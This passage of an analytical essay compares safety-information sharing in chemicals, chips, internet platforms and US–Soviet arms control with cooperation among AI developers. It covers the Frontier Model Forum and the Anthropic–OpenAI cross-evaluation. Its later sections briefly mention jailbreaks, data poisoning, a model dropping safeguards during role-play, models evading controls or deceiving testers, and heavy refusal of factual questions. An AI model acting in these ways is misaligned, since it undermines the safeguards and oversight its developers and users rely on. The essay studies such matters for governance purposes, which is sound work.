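The six codes contained over 100 management practices but no target for emissions. Members had to work continually to reduce waste, for example, but each decided what to reduce and by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year, every member assessed its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. Companies that made slow progress could expect embarrassment at meetings and offers of help. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short, and a board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". One reason was that competition law limits how far companies can punish each other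 for breaking a collective agreement.

King and Lenox could test the results unusually well because the federal government had required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. They collected data on 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies for the ten years to 1996. To make the releases comparable, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity. The law required emergency action after an accidental spill of one pound of arsenic but only after a spill of 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each factory by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

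The companies that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than those that stayed out, and they polluted more for their size and type. After the programme began, the yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 points among members, after King and Lenox allowed for size and other differences. A before-and-after comparison like the aviation one would make the programme look like a great success, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50 per cent over the ten years.

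Members of Responsible Care also improved more slowly than non-members relative to similar factories. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but few companies joined or left in those years, so that test had little power to detect an effect. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than non-members, making them look dirtier. King and Lenox therefore claim only that Responsible Care didn't make its members improve faster. They suggest it may have helped indirectly, by drawing the attention of campaigners and neighbours to companies outside it.

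Their explanation is that a code without penalties attracts firms that need protection from criticism and lets them reduce their efforts once they have joined. Membership made it hard to tell poor performers from good ones, and a company that had a bad accident could cite the code as evidence of care. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2004) regards this as a general difficulty, because the whole industry suffers if it fails to regulate itself, but each company can leave the effort to others.

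The companies in Responsible Care shared a vocabulary but could still do quite different things. Donnellon and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which people gave different meanings to an event but agreed on what to do about it.

### Chip makers

The members of SEMATECH shared technical knowledge rather than safety knowledge, but they competed more directly than any of the firms above. Fourteen American semiconductor producers formed this research consortium in 1987 because they were losing the market to Japanese companies. The Department of Defense worried about depending on foreign chips. The members accounted for about 75 per cent of the American industry, and the government paid a little under half of the initial budget of about $200 million, according to National Academies proceedings on the industry. A 1984 law had made such consortia easier to form by relaxing competition rules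 for joint research. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, by Ham, Linden and Appleyard, reports that firms had registered over 575 of them by the end of 1995.

*Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry* (Browning, Beyer and Shetler, 1995) uses interviews, observation and archives to trace how rival companies learned to work together at SEMATECH. The early period was disorderly. Many of the staff were on loan from member companies, and staff weren't sure what they could say to each other. Cooperation grew as some firms and individuals contributed without asking for an immediate or specific return, creating what Browning and colleagues call a moral community. Routines and structures followed from these changing habits. A few generous early contributions seem to have come before the rules, though organisers of a safety exchange might prefer to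 begin with rules.

SEMATECH's members disliked revealing their own production processes, so the consortium moved towards improving the machines they all bought from suppliers. Better machines helped every member without exposing anyone's designs. A member that contributed little faced no formal penalty but risked its standing with the others, and a member that left lost access to the results. Micron and LSI Logic both left in 1992.

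Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, used the accounts of all publicly traded American chip companies to estimate how membership in the SEMATECH research consortium changed a firm's behaviour. Members should have spent more on research if SEMATECH committed them to work that benefits everyone, and less if it let them share results and stop duplicating each other's work. Irwin and Klenow estimated that members cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, which supports the sharing explanation.

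American companies overtook the Japanese in world chip sales in about 1993, but a trade agreement with Japan and the growth of the personal computer also helped them. Speakers at the National Academies acknowledged that SEMATECH's effect on the industry was difficult to assess. The National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003) reviews a study by Link, Teece and Finan that estimated members' returns on a sample of projects, but a sample can't show what the whole programme achieved.

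If AI developers pooled their safety research, their total spending on it could fall too, because each might spend less if it could use the others' results. They might prevent this by also promising to keep up their budgets.

In the early 1990s the chip industry's trade association, with SEMATECH's support, began publishing a roadmap of the chip dimensions companies expected to reach and when. Firms could then plan around the same dates while keeping their designs secret. This is a good example of compatible mental models, since the firms agreed on what was coming without agreeing on how each would get there.

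### Internet platforms

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four large technology companies founded in 2017, shows how quickly rivals can act together when they have prepared. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook, and copies spread across other sites faster than staff could remove them. GIFCT then developed a protocol for such attacks.

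GIFCT members share hashes, numbers that a program computes from an image or video. A hash identifies a copy, but nobody can reconstruct the original from it. When one platform finds a video of an attack, it adds the hash to a shared database. Other platforms can check each new upload against the database and send matches to their own reviewers. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), by the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items, and GIFCT had 39 members, including the AI developer Anthropic.

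Members constantly exchange news of possible attacks, and GIFCT activates a formal response to those that meet its criteria. There are three kinds of response, which GIFCT doesn't rank. One is for attacks that the perpetrator has filmed. GIFCT's Operating Board must approve it before members can add hashes of the footage under a label for that attack. The other two are for attackers with a large online presence but no footage, and for events that are still unclear. GIFCT activated a response 14 times in 2025, and its *Incident Response Activity* lists 28 activations in 2026 up to 10 November. Broader criteria that GIFCT adopted in September 2025 may explain part of the increase.

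GIFCT members used the database to share information about footage of the attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, on 14 May 2022, but copies still spread widely. The shooting began at 2:30 p.m., and GIFCT activated its protocol at 4:52 p.m., according to ADL's *Agnostic About Extremism*. By the following evening, members had added about 870 distinct images and videos to the database (GIFCT, 2022). Twitch cut off the live broadcast within two minutes of the start of the attack, but viewers had already copied it. The Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, counted more than three million views across several sites. Its *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online* reports that some links stayed on Facebook for up to nine hours and that clips were still on Twitter after a day.

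GIFCT can be slower. It activated the protocol at 11:18 a.m. on 19 May 2026 after an attack in San Diego that it dates to 18 May, though its members had already been exchanging information (GIFCT, 2026). Members added about 110 distinct items before GIFCT closed the response two days later. The smaller number could mean that fewer versions were circulating or that members caught fewer of them.

GIFCT's published figures count hashes and activations, which measure members' activity but not how many people still saw a video or how many were spared from seeing it. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who advises the Counter Extremism Project, argued after the Buffalo attack that GIFCT should explain why it had failed despite the experience of Christchurch. Nobody knows how far the Buffalo video would have spread without the protocol, so there is no good baseline for judging whether GIFCT failed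 or succeeded.

GIFCT members decide for themselves what to do about a match, and they face no penalty for ignoring a hash. X, formerly Twitter and one of the founders, left in 2025 to concentrate on its internal work, according to GIFCT. Members do not have to agree on what terrorism is. They limit the database to severe content that nearly all of them would recognise, and they have commented on only about 2 per cent of one another's hashes. They share a dataset and a procedure, much as Grinnell's collectors shared a form. Hashes suit this arrangement because they leave little room for interpretation, unlike a report that an AI model has deceived its testers.

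The members could act quickly because they had settled in advance which events count, who decides, where the information goes and what each platform remains free to do. When an attack happens, they need to recognise it as a known kind. An unfamiliar AI failure might not fit any category that developers had prepared.

### Differences from AI developers

| | What firms shared | Through whom | What a defector risked | Measured result | Common understanding |
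|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Standards, inspections, reports of failures | An institute that the utilities fund | Embarrassment, higher premiums, the regulator | Reactor output up from 56% to 88% of the maximum, 1980–2000; nobody to compare with | Close to one model of how to run a plant |
| CAST and ASIAS | Studies of crashes, then flight data | A joint body of industry and government | Closer surveillance | Fatality risk down 83%, 1998–2008; nobody to compare with | A dataset and agreed hazards and remedies |
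| Responsible Care | Codes and advice | A trade association | Embarrassment | Industry emissions down nearly 50%; members no faster than others | A vocabulary |
| SEMATECH | Production methods and tests of machines | A consortium with government funding | Loss of standing or access | Members' research spending down about $300 million a year | Similar expectations, private designs |
| GIFCT | Hashes and alerts | A non-profit that member companies govern | No formal penalty | Counts of activity only | A dataset and a procedure |

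The two programmes with the most impressive safety records, INPO and CAST, were backed by a regulator. King and Lenox make the same comparison between INPO and Responsible Care, and suggest that industries need "informed outsiders" who know enough to judge a company but have no stake in its success. Five cases can't prove this, especially since the nuclear and aviation industries also had accidents that nobody could hide.

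American utilities hardly competed with one another when they founded INPO. Most had a regional monopoly and charged prices that a public commission approved, so a utility lost no customers by teaching a neighbour to run its reactor better. AI developers compete for the same customers and investors. Of the five cases, INPO is therefore the weakest guide to how they would behave, although its members shared knowledge the most thoroughly.

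Airlines are a better comparison, because they have competed hard on fares and routes since Congress deregulated them in 1978. They could share safety data partly because knowing how to avoid flying into a mountain doesn't help a rival win passengers. In AI, safety knowledge and commercially useful knowledge overlap more. An explanation of why a model evaded its controls may reveal how the company trained it, and a better method of making models follow instructions also makes them more useful to customers.

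A plane crash is visible to everyone and easy to count, but when an AI model misbehaves in an internal test, its developer may be the only one who can see the evidence. Even if AI developers matched aviation's methods, they would have trouble knowing whether accidents were becoming rarer.

SEMATECH's members faced an outside threat from foreign competitors, and the platforms in GIFCT faced one from terrorists. For an AI developer, the threat includes its rivals. AI developers might find it easier to cooperate against an outside danger, such as criminals who steal models, than against a danger that one of them is creating.

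### Building the missing conditions

Most of these favourable conditions had to be created. The American government required factories to report their chemical releases, and King and Lenox needed those reports to make their comparison. Congress relaxed competition law before SEMATECH began. Airlines and the FAA have moved from counting crashes to analysing the records of ordinary flights, because crashes are now too rare to teach much. A government could similarly define a reportable AI incident, protect developers who exchange reports from competition lawsuits, and give inspectors access to internal tests. A body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers run themselves, or the planned AI standards body would also need such inspectors to avoid the fate of Responsible Care.

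Insurance could supply part of the penalty. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can act as private regulators by inspecting their customers, requiring precautions and charging more for greater risk. He thinks they can help most with rare catastrophes, which companies tend to underestimate and which may cost more than a company could pay. For AI he recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned jointly by the leading developers, to cover the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude. The nuclear utilities have a similar arrangement. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to form by itself, so he proposes that governments make this cover compulsory and forbid each developer from setting up its own captive insurer.

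Trout, who works for a company that insures AI but didn't fund the study, reports that insurers have often failed as regulators. Some have charged too little to win customers, and others have encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information. A single insurer would avoid the first problem, since it has no competitors to undercut. The second could be worse in AI, where a developer may be the only party able to see a fault. A premium would also have to outweigh the rewards of getting ahead, which are very large in Gan's model.

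Governments can't easily copy the utilities' lack of competition. They could set a common limit on the pace of development, which would leave companies less to compete for, but then the limit would achieve much of what sharing was meant to achieve. A government that starts building a regulator, an insurer and a reporting system in a crunch period will also probably finish too late. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was four years old when the utilities founded INPO, and CAST gave itself ten years to reach its goal.

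A national regulator also has no power over foreign rivals. Nuclear operators partly overcame this by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Its members visit each other's plants, and from the start they included Soviet and American operators. But there too, the companies were not competing for each other's customers, and no single agency could back the association by closing plants in every member's country.

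## American and Soviet understanding of nuclear risk

The American and Soviet governments had no agency above them either, and they were enemies. Each aimed thousands of nuclear weapons at the other and hid much of what it knew about them, but the two governments still came to agree on some of the dangers and some ways of avoiding them. No other pair of enemies has left such a full record of reaching this kind of agreement. The record consists mostly of treaties, memoirs and speeches, and nobody used a questionnaire to compare the two sides' mental models.

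### Learning the same things separately

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee to build a bomb, according to Holloway, a historian of the Soviet nuclear programme. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments first tried to agree on international control of atomic energy, in talks with several other governments at the United Nations. The attempt failed, and Soviet leaders rejected the American plan as a trick to preserve the American monopoly on the bomb.

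In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), Joseph Nye examined what the two sides had learned since then in five areas: the weapons' destructive power, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the kinds of forces needed to deter an attack. Nye, a political scientist, had worked on these questions in the State Department. He counted a government as having learned when new knowledge changed what it took its interests to be. *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011) lists four areas in which the two governments' beliefs had converged, leaving out the fifth.

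| Area | What both governments came to think | Early joint step | Years after 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | A nuclear war would be a catastrophe for both | Joint statement by Reagan and Gorbachev, 1985 | 40 |
| Control of weapons | Accidents and false alarms could start a war | Hotline between the capitals, 1963 | 18 |
| Spread to other countries | Exported nuclear technology would not stay peaceful | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 |
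| Arms race | It was expensive and unstable | First treaty limiting missile defences, 1972 | 27 |
| Deterrent forces | No clear agreement on which weapons deterrence needs | None comparable | – |

Nye argues that in each of the four areas, the two sides learned separately and cooperated later. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev recalled that he couldn't sleep for several days after he took office in 1953 and learned the facts about nuclear weapons. He then became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons", but added that the country must still be prepared. Winston Churchill reached a similar view of the hydrogen bomb in the mid-1950s. The two men could reach these views independently because each government had its own weapons tests and calculations. The two sides had compatible models of nuclear war some 30 years before Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared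 that nobody could win one.

A crisis could speed up agreement. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the two governments agreed on the hotline within eight months and on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere within ten. But their scientists had been discussing how to detect tests since 1958, so the crisis gave leaders a reason to finish work that others had begun.

### How American ideas reached Soviet experts

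Nye's account fits the hydrogen bomb better than it fits missile defence, where one side had a theory and had to persuade the other of it. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty to a group of American physicists, economists and strategists, many of whom worked for presidential committees or for RAND, a research institute that advised the air force. Emanuel Adler, also a political scientist, calls them an epistemic community, meaning a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and the aims of policy.

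Their argument about missile defence was surprising at the time. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 90% of the victim's. The remaining 100 could still ruin the attacker, so neither side attacks. If one side then builds a shield that can stop 100 missiles, it could strike first and escape retaliation. To land 100 missiles in return, the other side would need 2,000, since 200 would survive and the shield would stop 100 of them. So a shield that protects only cities can make both sides build more weapons and fear a first strike.

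Americans developed most of this theory between 1958 and 1960, and the Kennedy administration brought several of them into government. Soviet and American scientists also met at the Pugwash conferences, an unofficial series on the dangers of nuclear weapons. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. A smaller Soviet-American group began meeting in 1965 and continued for ten years.

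Soviet leaders were slow to accept the argument against missile defence. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin was indignant at the idea that defending one's own people could be wrong. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each side to two defended sites.

Adler argues that the treaty grew out of American ideas, but he also says that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were ahead in the technology, wanted recognition as equals, hoped for better relations with the West and needed the money at home. A leader who thought the American model was nonsense could have signed for any of these reasons, so the treaty is weak evidence that Soviet leaders had adopted it. Soviet military journals did begin to debate a change of doctrine in 1964 and 1965, which fits Adler's account, but the Cuban missile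 crisis had just happened and may have prompted the debate instead.

Adler also describes the American experts as an alliance of factions that agreed on enough to oppose their rivals in Washington. They did not need a single view to influence their own government or the Soviet one, which is relevant to AI developers.

### Did the Soviet military accept that it was vulnerable?

Critics of arms control thought the agreement was an illusion. In 1977 Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia, argued that Soviet officers believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, while Americans naively assumed that everyone thought as they did. He had good evidence. In 1965 Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned in print that rejecting the possibility of victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament". The Soviet Union also spent heavily on air defence and civil defence, and built large missiles that could destroy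 American missiles in their silos.

Some of the evidence against Pipes comes from the same year. In 1965 General Talenskii wrote that there was no more dangerous illusion than the idea that nuclear war could still serve politics. Soviet officers therefore disagreed, and a quotation from either man would mislead a reader about the rest. In 1977 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev publicly denied seeking superiority. Raymond Garthoff, who had been on the American delegation to the arms talks, used restricted Soviet military journals to argue that senior officers did recognise mutual deterrence.

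American doctrine did not fully accept vulnerability to nuclear attack. Around 1980 the official strategy was to be able to deny the Soviet Union victory at any level of nuclear war, and in 1983 Reagan announced a research programme on a missile shield. Nye calls mutual assured destruction "a fact, not a policy". Each side knew that the other could destroy it, and both wanted to change that.

Much of the disagreement between Pipes and Garthoff depends on which of these one means by accepting vulnerability. Neither government adopted vulnerability as a goal, but both behaved as if it were a fact, since they never fought each other directly. The other camp's predictions did badly. In 1979 the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger expected American nuclear weakness to increase Soviet risk-taking exponentially, and Nye says the opposite happened. Nye overstates this slightly, because Soviet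 troops invaded Afghanistan that same year, though they stayed away from American forces.

Outsiders judged each superpower by its weapons and published doctrine, but neither was a reliable guide to what its leaders would do. AI companies face a similar problem when they read each other's safety policies. The people who write a policy may also disagree with one another, and they may not include the managers who make decisions in an emergency.

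### Rules for ships that kept following each other

The two navies needed less insight into each other to reach an agreement. During the 1960s their ships and aircraft shadowed each other at close range, and crews harassed one another. After several incidents in the Sea of Japan, the United States proposed talks in spring 1968. The Soviet government did not reply until November 1970. Delegations met in October 1971 and May 1972. The American navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972 (Federation of American Scientists).

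The navies agreed on how to behave while spying on each other, but not to stop spying or to explain their missions. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, bars crews from simulating an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, dangerously firing flares or launching objects towards it, shining searchlights into a ship's bridge or a cockpit, using lasers harmfully, or jamming communications.

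Crews also have a common code for saying what they are about to do. Since 1974 they have added their own signals to the international ones that all ships use. A ship sends the group YV1 to show that the signals after it come from the American-Soviet list, and can then announce, for instance, that it is doing oceanographic work. Crews send the signals by flag, flashing light or radio, and on the radio they use plain call signs such as "U.S. warship" and "Russian warship". The signals are much like the emergency lights in Klein and colleagues' account of motorway driving, since a captain can predict another ship's next move without knowing why it is there.

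The American navy can quickly raise an incident with the Russian naval attaché in Washington, and it tells its officers not to call this a diplomatic protest. The crew has 15 working days to send a full report with a timeline, a plotted chart and, if possible, video that shows part of its own ship for perspective. Officers from the two navies, rather than diplomats, then discuss the year's cases at an annual meeting, where each side brings evidence that the other can check. At the first review, in 1973, the American and Soviet navies extended the ban on simulated attacks to cover civilian ships.

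The U.S. Navy says that the agreement "greatly reduced friction" between the two fleets, and the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called it a quiet success in 1985. Both are probably right, but the navy helps to run the arrangement it was judging, and relations between the two countries were improving for other reasons in 1972. There is also no similar pair of fleets without an agreement to compare them with. Later agreements are some indirect evidence that it worked. Eleven other NATO members signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union (European Leadership Network), and in 1989 the American and Soviet armed forces used it as the model for an agreement that also covered land and territorial waters.

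The rules worked less well against deliberate provocation. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to contest their right to sail through Soviet territorial waters, where the 1972 agreement did not apply. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft flew very low past the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic (U.S. Naval Institute). The Americans objected to such behaviour at that year's review in Naples, according to Stars and Stripes (2016). The navies held another review in July 2019, nearly three decades after the Soviet Union dissolved.

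The naval agreement was easier than a pause in AI training would be, because a collision hurts both crews and the other side always sees a dangerous manoeuvre, whereas a training run can be kept secret. An exchange about AI agents that attack other companies' systems would be closer to the naval case, because the victim can keep a record of the attack.

### Secrets within one side

The negotiators at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, had a harder task than the navies because they had to discuss the weapons each side owned. According to Nye, Soviet military leaders complained that the Americans kept discussing sensitive military information in front of the Soviet delegation's civilian members. He cites Garthoff and Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, both of whom had direct knowledge of the diplomacy. The complaint is good evidence that officers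 wanted to keep civilians uninformed. It doesn't establish how much the civilians already knew, so it doesn't confirm the popular story that they didn't know how many weapons their own country had.

A useful side effect of the American habit was that people within the Soviet delegation learned more from each other. The talks also taught some of the Soviet officers about Congress and how it could affect an agreement, which they had known little about. Nye credits the talks with producing a more sophisticated generation of younger military leaders. At first, both delegations worked largely from American estimates of Soviet forces. The Soviet government first put agreed figures for its own strategic weapons into a treaty in SALT II, in 1979, ten years after the talks began.

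Americans also had trouble knowing their own side's plans. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay of the Strategic Air Command told Robert Sprague, a civilian investigating how vulnerable American bombers were, that he would strike first if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied that it was his own policy. A Soviet analyst who understood the president's policy perfectly would still have been wrong about what the bombers might do.

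A rival AI developer could face the same difficulty, and so could its own directors. Its safety staff may not know what the security team has found, and neither may know what the chief executive has promised an investor. A company that tells a competitor how it will respond to a warning must make sure its own departments agree. Outside evaluators may help for the same reason the American negotiators did: a finding they present to the whole company reaches people whom colleagues had left out.

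### Able Archer

By 1983 the American and Soviet governments had a hotline and rules for encounters between their navies, and they had held arms talks for two decades. That November, NATO staff held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. That year, the script had imaginary forces go to general alert, and staff tested new message formats.

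NATO held its Able Archer exercise in November 1983, when tensions with the Soviet Union were already high. Since 1981, Soviet agents abroad had been watching for signs of a surprise nuclear attack under a programme called RYaN. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. NATO was also about to deploy new American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some of their aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the American air force's intelligence chief in Europe, saw signs of this and advised against raising the American alert level.

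People still disagree about how close this came to war. In 1984 the American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews the agencies' work, reexamined the evidence and concluded that the Soviet fear had probably been real. Its report, released in 2015, said the United States might have unknowingly put relations on a hair trigger, and that Perroots had acted on instinct rather than good information. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used Eastern European archives to argue that Soviet and allied intelligence knew they were watching an exercise, and that the leadership did not expect an attack.

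Miles makes the stronger case about how close war was. Putting some aircraft on alert is an ordinary precaution, and nobody has produced a Soviet order that assumed an attack was coming. But archives in Eastern Europe can't establish what a few old and ill men in Moscow feared, and many of Moscow's records remain closed.

American experts examined the same event in 1984 and 1990 and reached opposite conclusions about what the Soviet leaders believed. Whichever account is right, the Americans understood Soviet fears poorly. In November 1983, 38 years into the nuclear age, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to tell them nobody intended it. The shared belief that nuclear war would be a catastrophe gave little protection here, and could even have made things worse, because a government that fears such a war has more reason to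 watch for signs of an attack.

### Forty years and a few months

Of the four kinds of thing that parties could share, the two governments did best on basic facts. They understood the hydrogen bomb within a few years of testing it, without talking to each other, but facts about each other's weapons took much longer. They did next best on procedures, setting up the hotline 18 years after the first atomic bombs and agreeing on naval rules after 27 years. After 38 years, their knowledge of how the other side thought was still unreliable. From the 1960s they shared the goals of avoiding nuclear war and keeping the weapons from spreading, but otherwise they went on competing. Under Gorbachev, in the 1980s, Soviet leaders began to treat security as something the two countries could only have together. *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia entry, contrasts this with Khrushchev, who had presented peaceful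 coexistence as a tool for defeating capitalism. Gorbachev also let American scientists bring seismic equipment close to Soviet nuclear test sites.

Forty years is too long a figure to compare with a crunch period, though, because much of it was spent waiting for somebody to be willing. The navies went from their first meeting to a signature in less than eight months. The armed forces' agreement of 1989 also took about eight months to draft, over six meetings, with the naval agreement as a template. So a few months may be enough to agree on signals, contacts and forbidden actions if the people who would have to follow them are already talking and have something to copy.

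Mutual understanding seems harder to speed up. Soviet officers came to understand Congress through years of talks with Americans, and scientists spent most of a decade at conferences before the argument about missile defence appeared in a treaty. AI developers already share much technical knowledge, but they have had nothing like a hydrogen bomb test, which gave both governments the same idea of what they were dealing with. Developers who disagree about whether their systems are dangerous can't expect to settle that in a few months of talks. They could still agree on what each will do, and whom it will call, if a particular test fails.

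## Agreements among AI companies, governments and outside researchers

Since March 2025 the leading AI companies have signed information-sharing agreements with each other and with several governments, and two of them have tested each other's models. Most of these arrangements deal with attacks, weaknesses and internal controls. They do little to help a company predict what a competitor will do when one of its own models fails a test.

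### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that leading AI developers set up in July 2023 to work together on safety. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all of them signed a voluntary agreement to share information with each other. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

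- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data);
- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work;
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

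The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members can use the information they receive. All concern safety and security, such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. These limits matter because safety knowledge about AI is often commercially useful. Suppose one member, Alder, tells another, Birch, that its model drops its safeguards when a user asks it to play a character. Birch can use this to test and repair its own model but not to build a better role-playing product. The repair might improve the product anyway, and Alder would find it hard to tell which purpose Birch had in mind. The Forum doesn't describe any penalty for breaking these limits.

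After the first year, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, all of which the agreement covers. The Forum had used some of this material to write guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or harmful ends. It later called the results promising and said the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gave no figures and didn't name any company that had made changes.

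The companies support the Forum, and nobody outside appears to have checked its account. Counting reports wouldn't settle much either. In experiments by Steinel, Utz and Koning, self-interested players kept sharing information but held back the most important items. A better check would be to measure how long jailbreaks reported by one member keep working on the other members' models.

The third category is probably the hardest to share. A company that finds its unreleased model to be unusually good at cyberattacks has learned about a danger, but also that it may be ahead of its competitors. The Forum's examples are mostly vulnerabilities and protocols, so it is unclear how much members tell each other about capabilities. Since the agreement is voluntary, a silent member may have found nothing or may be withholding what it found.

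The Forum treats incident reporting separately, as formally notifying a government after a serious event. It recommends that companies share near misses and early warning signs through voluntary channels, and warns that they will share less if doing so exposes them to reporting duties. This is probably right, and INPO's inspectors benefited from similar discretion. But INPO could go to the regulator as a last resort, and the Forum has announced no such arrangement. AI companies would therefore learn about one another's near misses, which are so useful to airlines, only through voluntary sharing.

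The published terms also do not commit members to telling each other what would make them delay a release or who could order a halt, though members do exchange facts about attacks and dangerous abilities. This exchange may still have taught their staff whom to call. Before the agreement, the Forum had already put researchers in touch with their counterparts at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI reported on misuse of its models. These contacts are the beginning of a transactive memory, though only among six companies.

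### A common interest in stopping copies

In April 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were reported to be using the Forum to share information about rivals that copy their models through distillation. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, which costs much less than developing the abilities from scratch. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes the companies as protecting their commercial edge against cheaper Chinese competitors.

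The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, gave Congress a safety reason in June. He testified that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, so anyone who obtains an openly released copy can misuse it (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Both reasons are plausible, and here they lead to the same action. A company that shares a list of suspicious accounts also reveals little about its own models.

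The SEMATECH chip makers also found it easier to cooperate when the threat came from abroad. The AI companies seem to be coming to see another group of developers as a common danger. If they later need to agree with Chinese developers on when to stop training, their shared view of those developers as thieves could make an agreement harder to reach.

### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both published their results that August as *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*.

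Each company found faults in both sets of models. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. When asked factual questions without internet access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

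Whether it is worse to refuse or to guess depends on what the test's writers think a model is for. Cronin and Weingart would call a difference in these views a representational gap. The exercise at least let each company see what the other counts as a failure, which makes it the closest AI developers have come to a deliberate effort at cross-understanding.

The companies warned that the exercise was not an exact comparison, because each had different access to the other's models and knew its own models far better. They looked for things a model might attempt in artificial situations, and did not estimate how often it would do so in ordinary use.

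A larger limit is that the companies tested only released models. Outside researchers could have learned much of the same, although the companies had relaxed some of their safeguards for the exercise. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 a few weeks before the results came out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on how soon a company learns about its rival's unreleased progress, and the exercise didn't shorten that delay.

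The exchange did not end the rivalry either. In the same month, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. It is encouraging that the two companies could evidently continue a narrow exchange during a commercial dispute, though the exchange required little of either.

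### How alike the companies' safety policies are

Nobody appears to have measured mental models across AI developers as Lim and Klein did across soldiers. The closest study may be *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what such companies should do, and 51 experts replied. On average, respondents agreed with every statement, and 98 per cent agreed that a company should assess risks before releasing a model and let outsiders audit its models.

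That is an impressive level of agreement, but the survey scale records only how much people agree with a statement. Two experts can both favour outside audits while one expects an audit to stop a dangerous release and the other expects it to reassure customers. The researchers also compared companies as a group with universities and civil society, so the survey can't show how alike the staff of two rival companies are.

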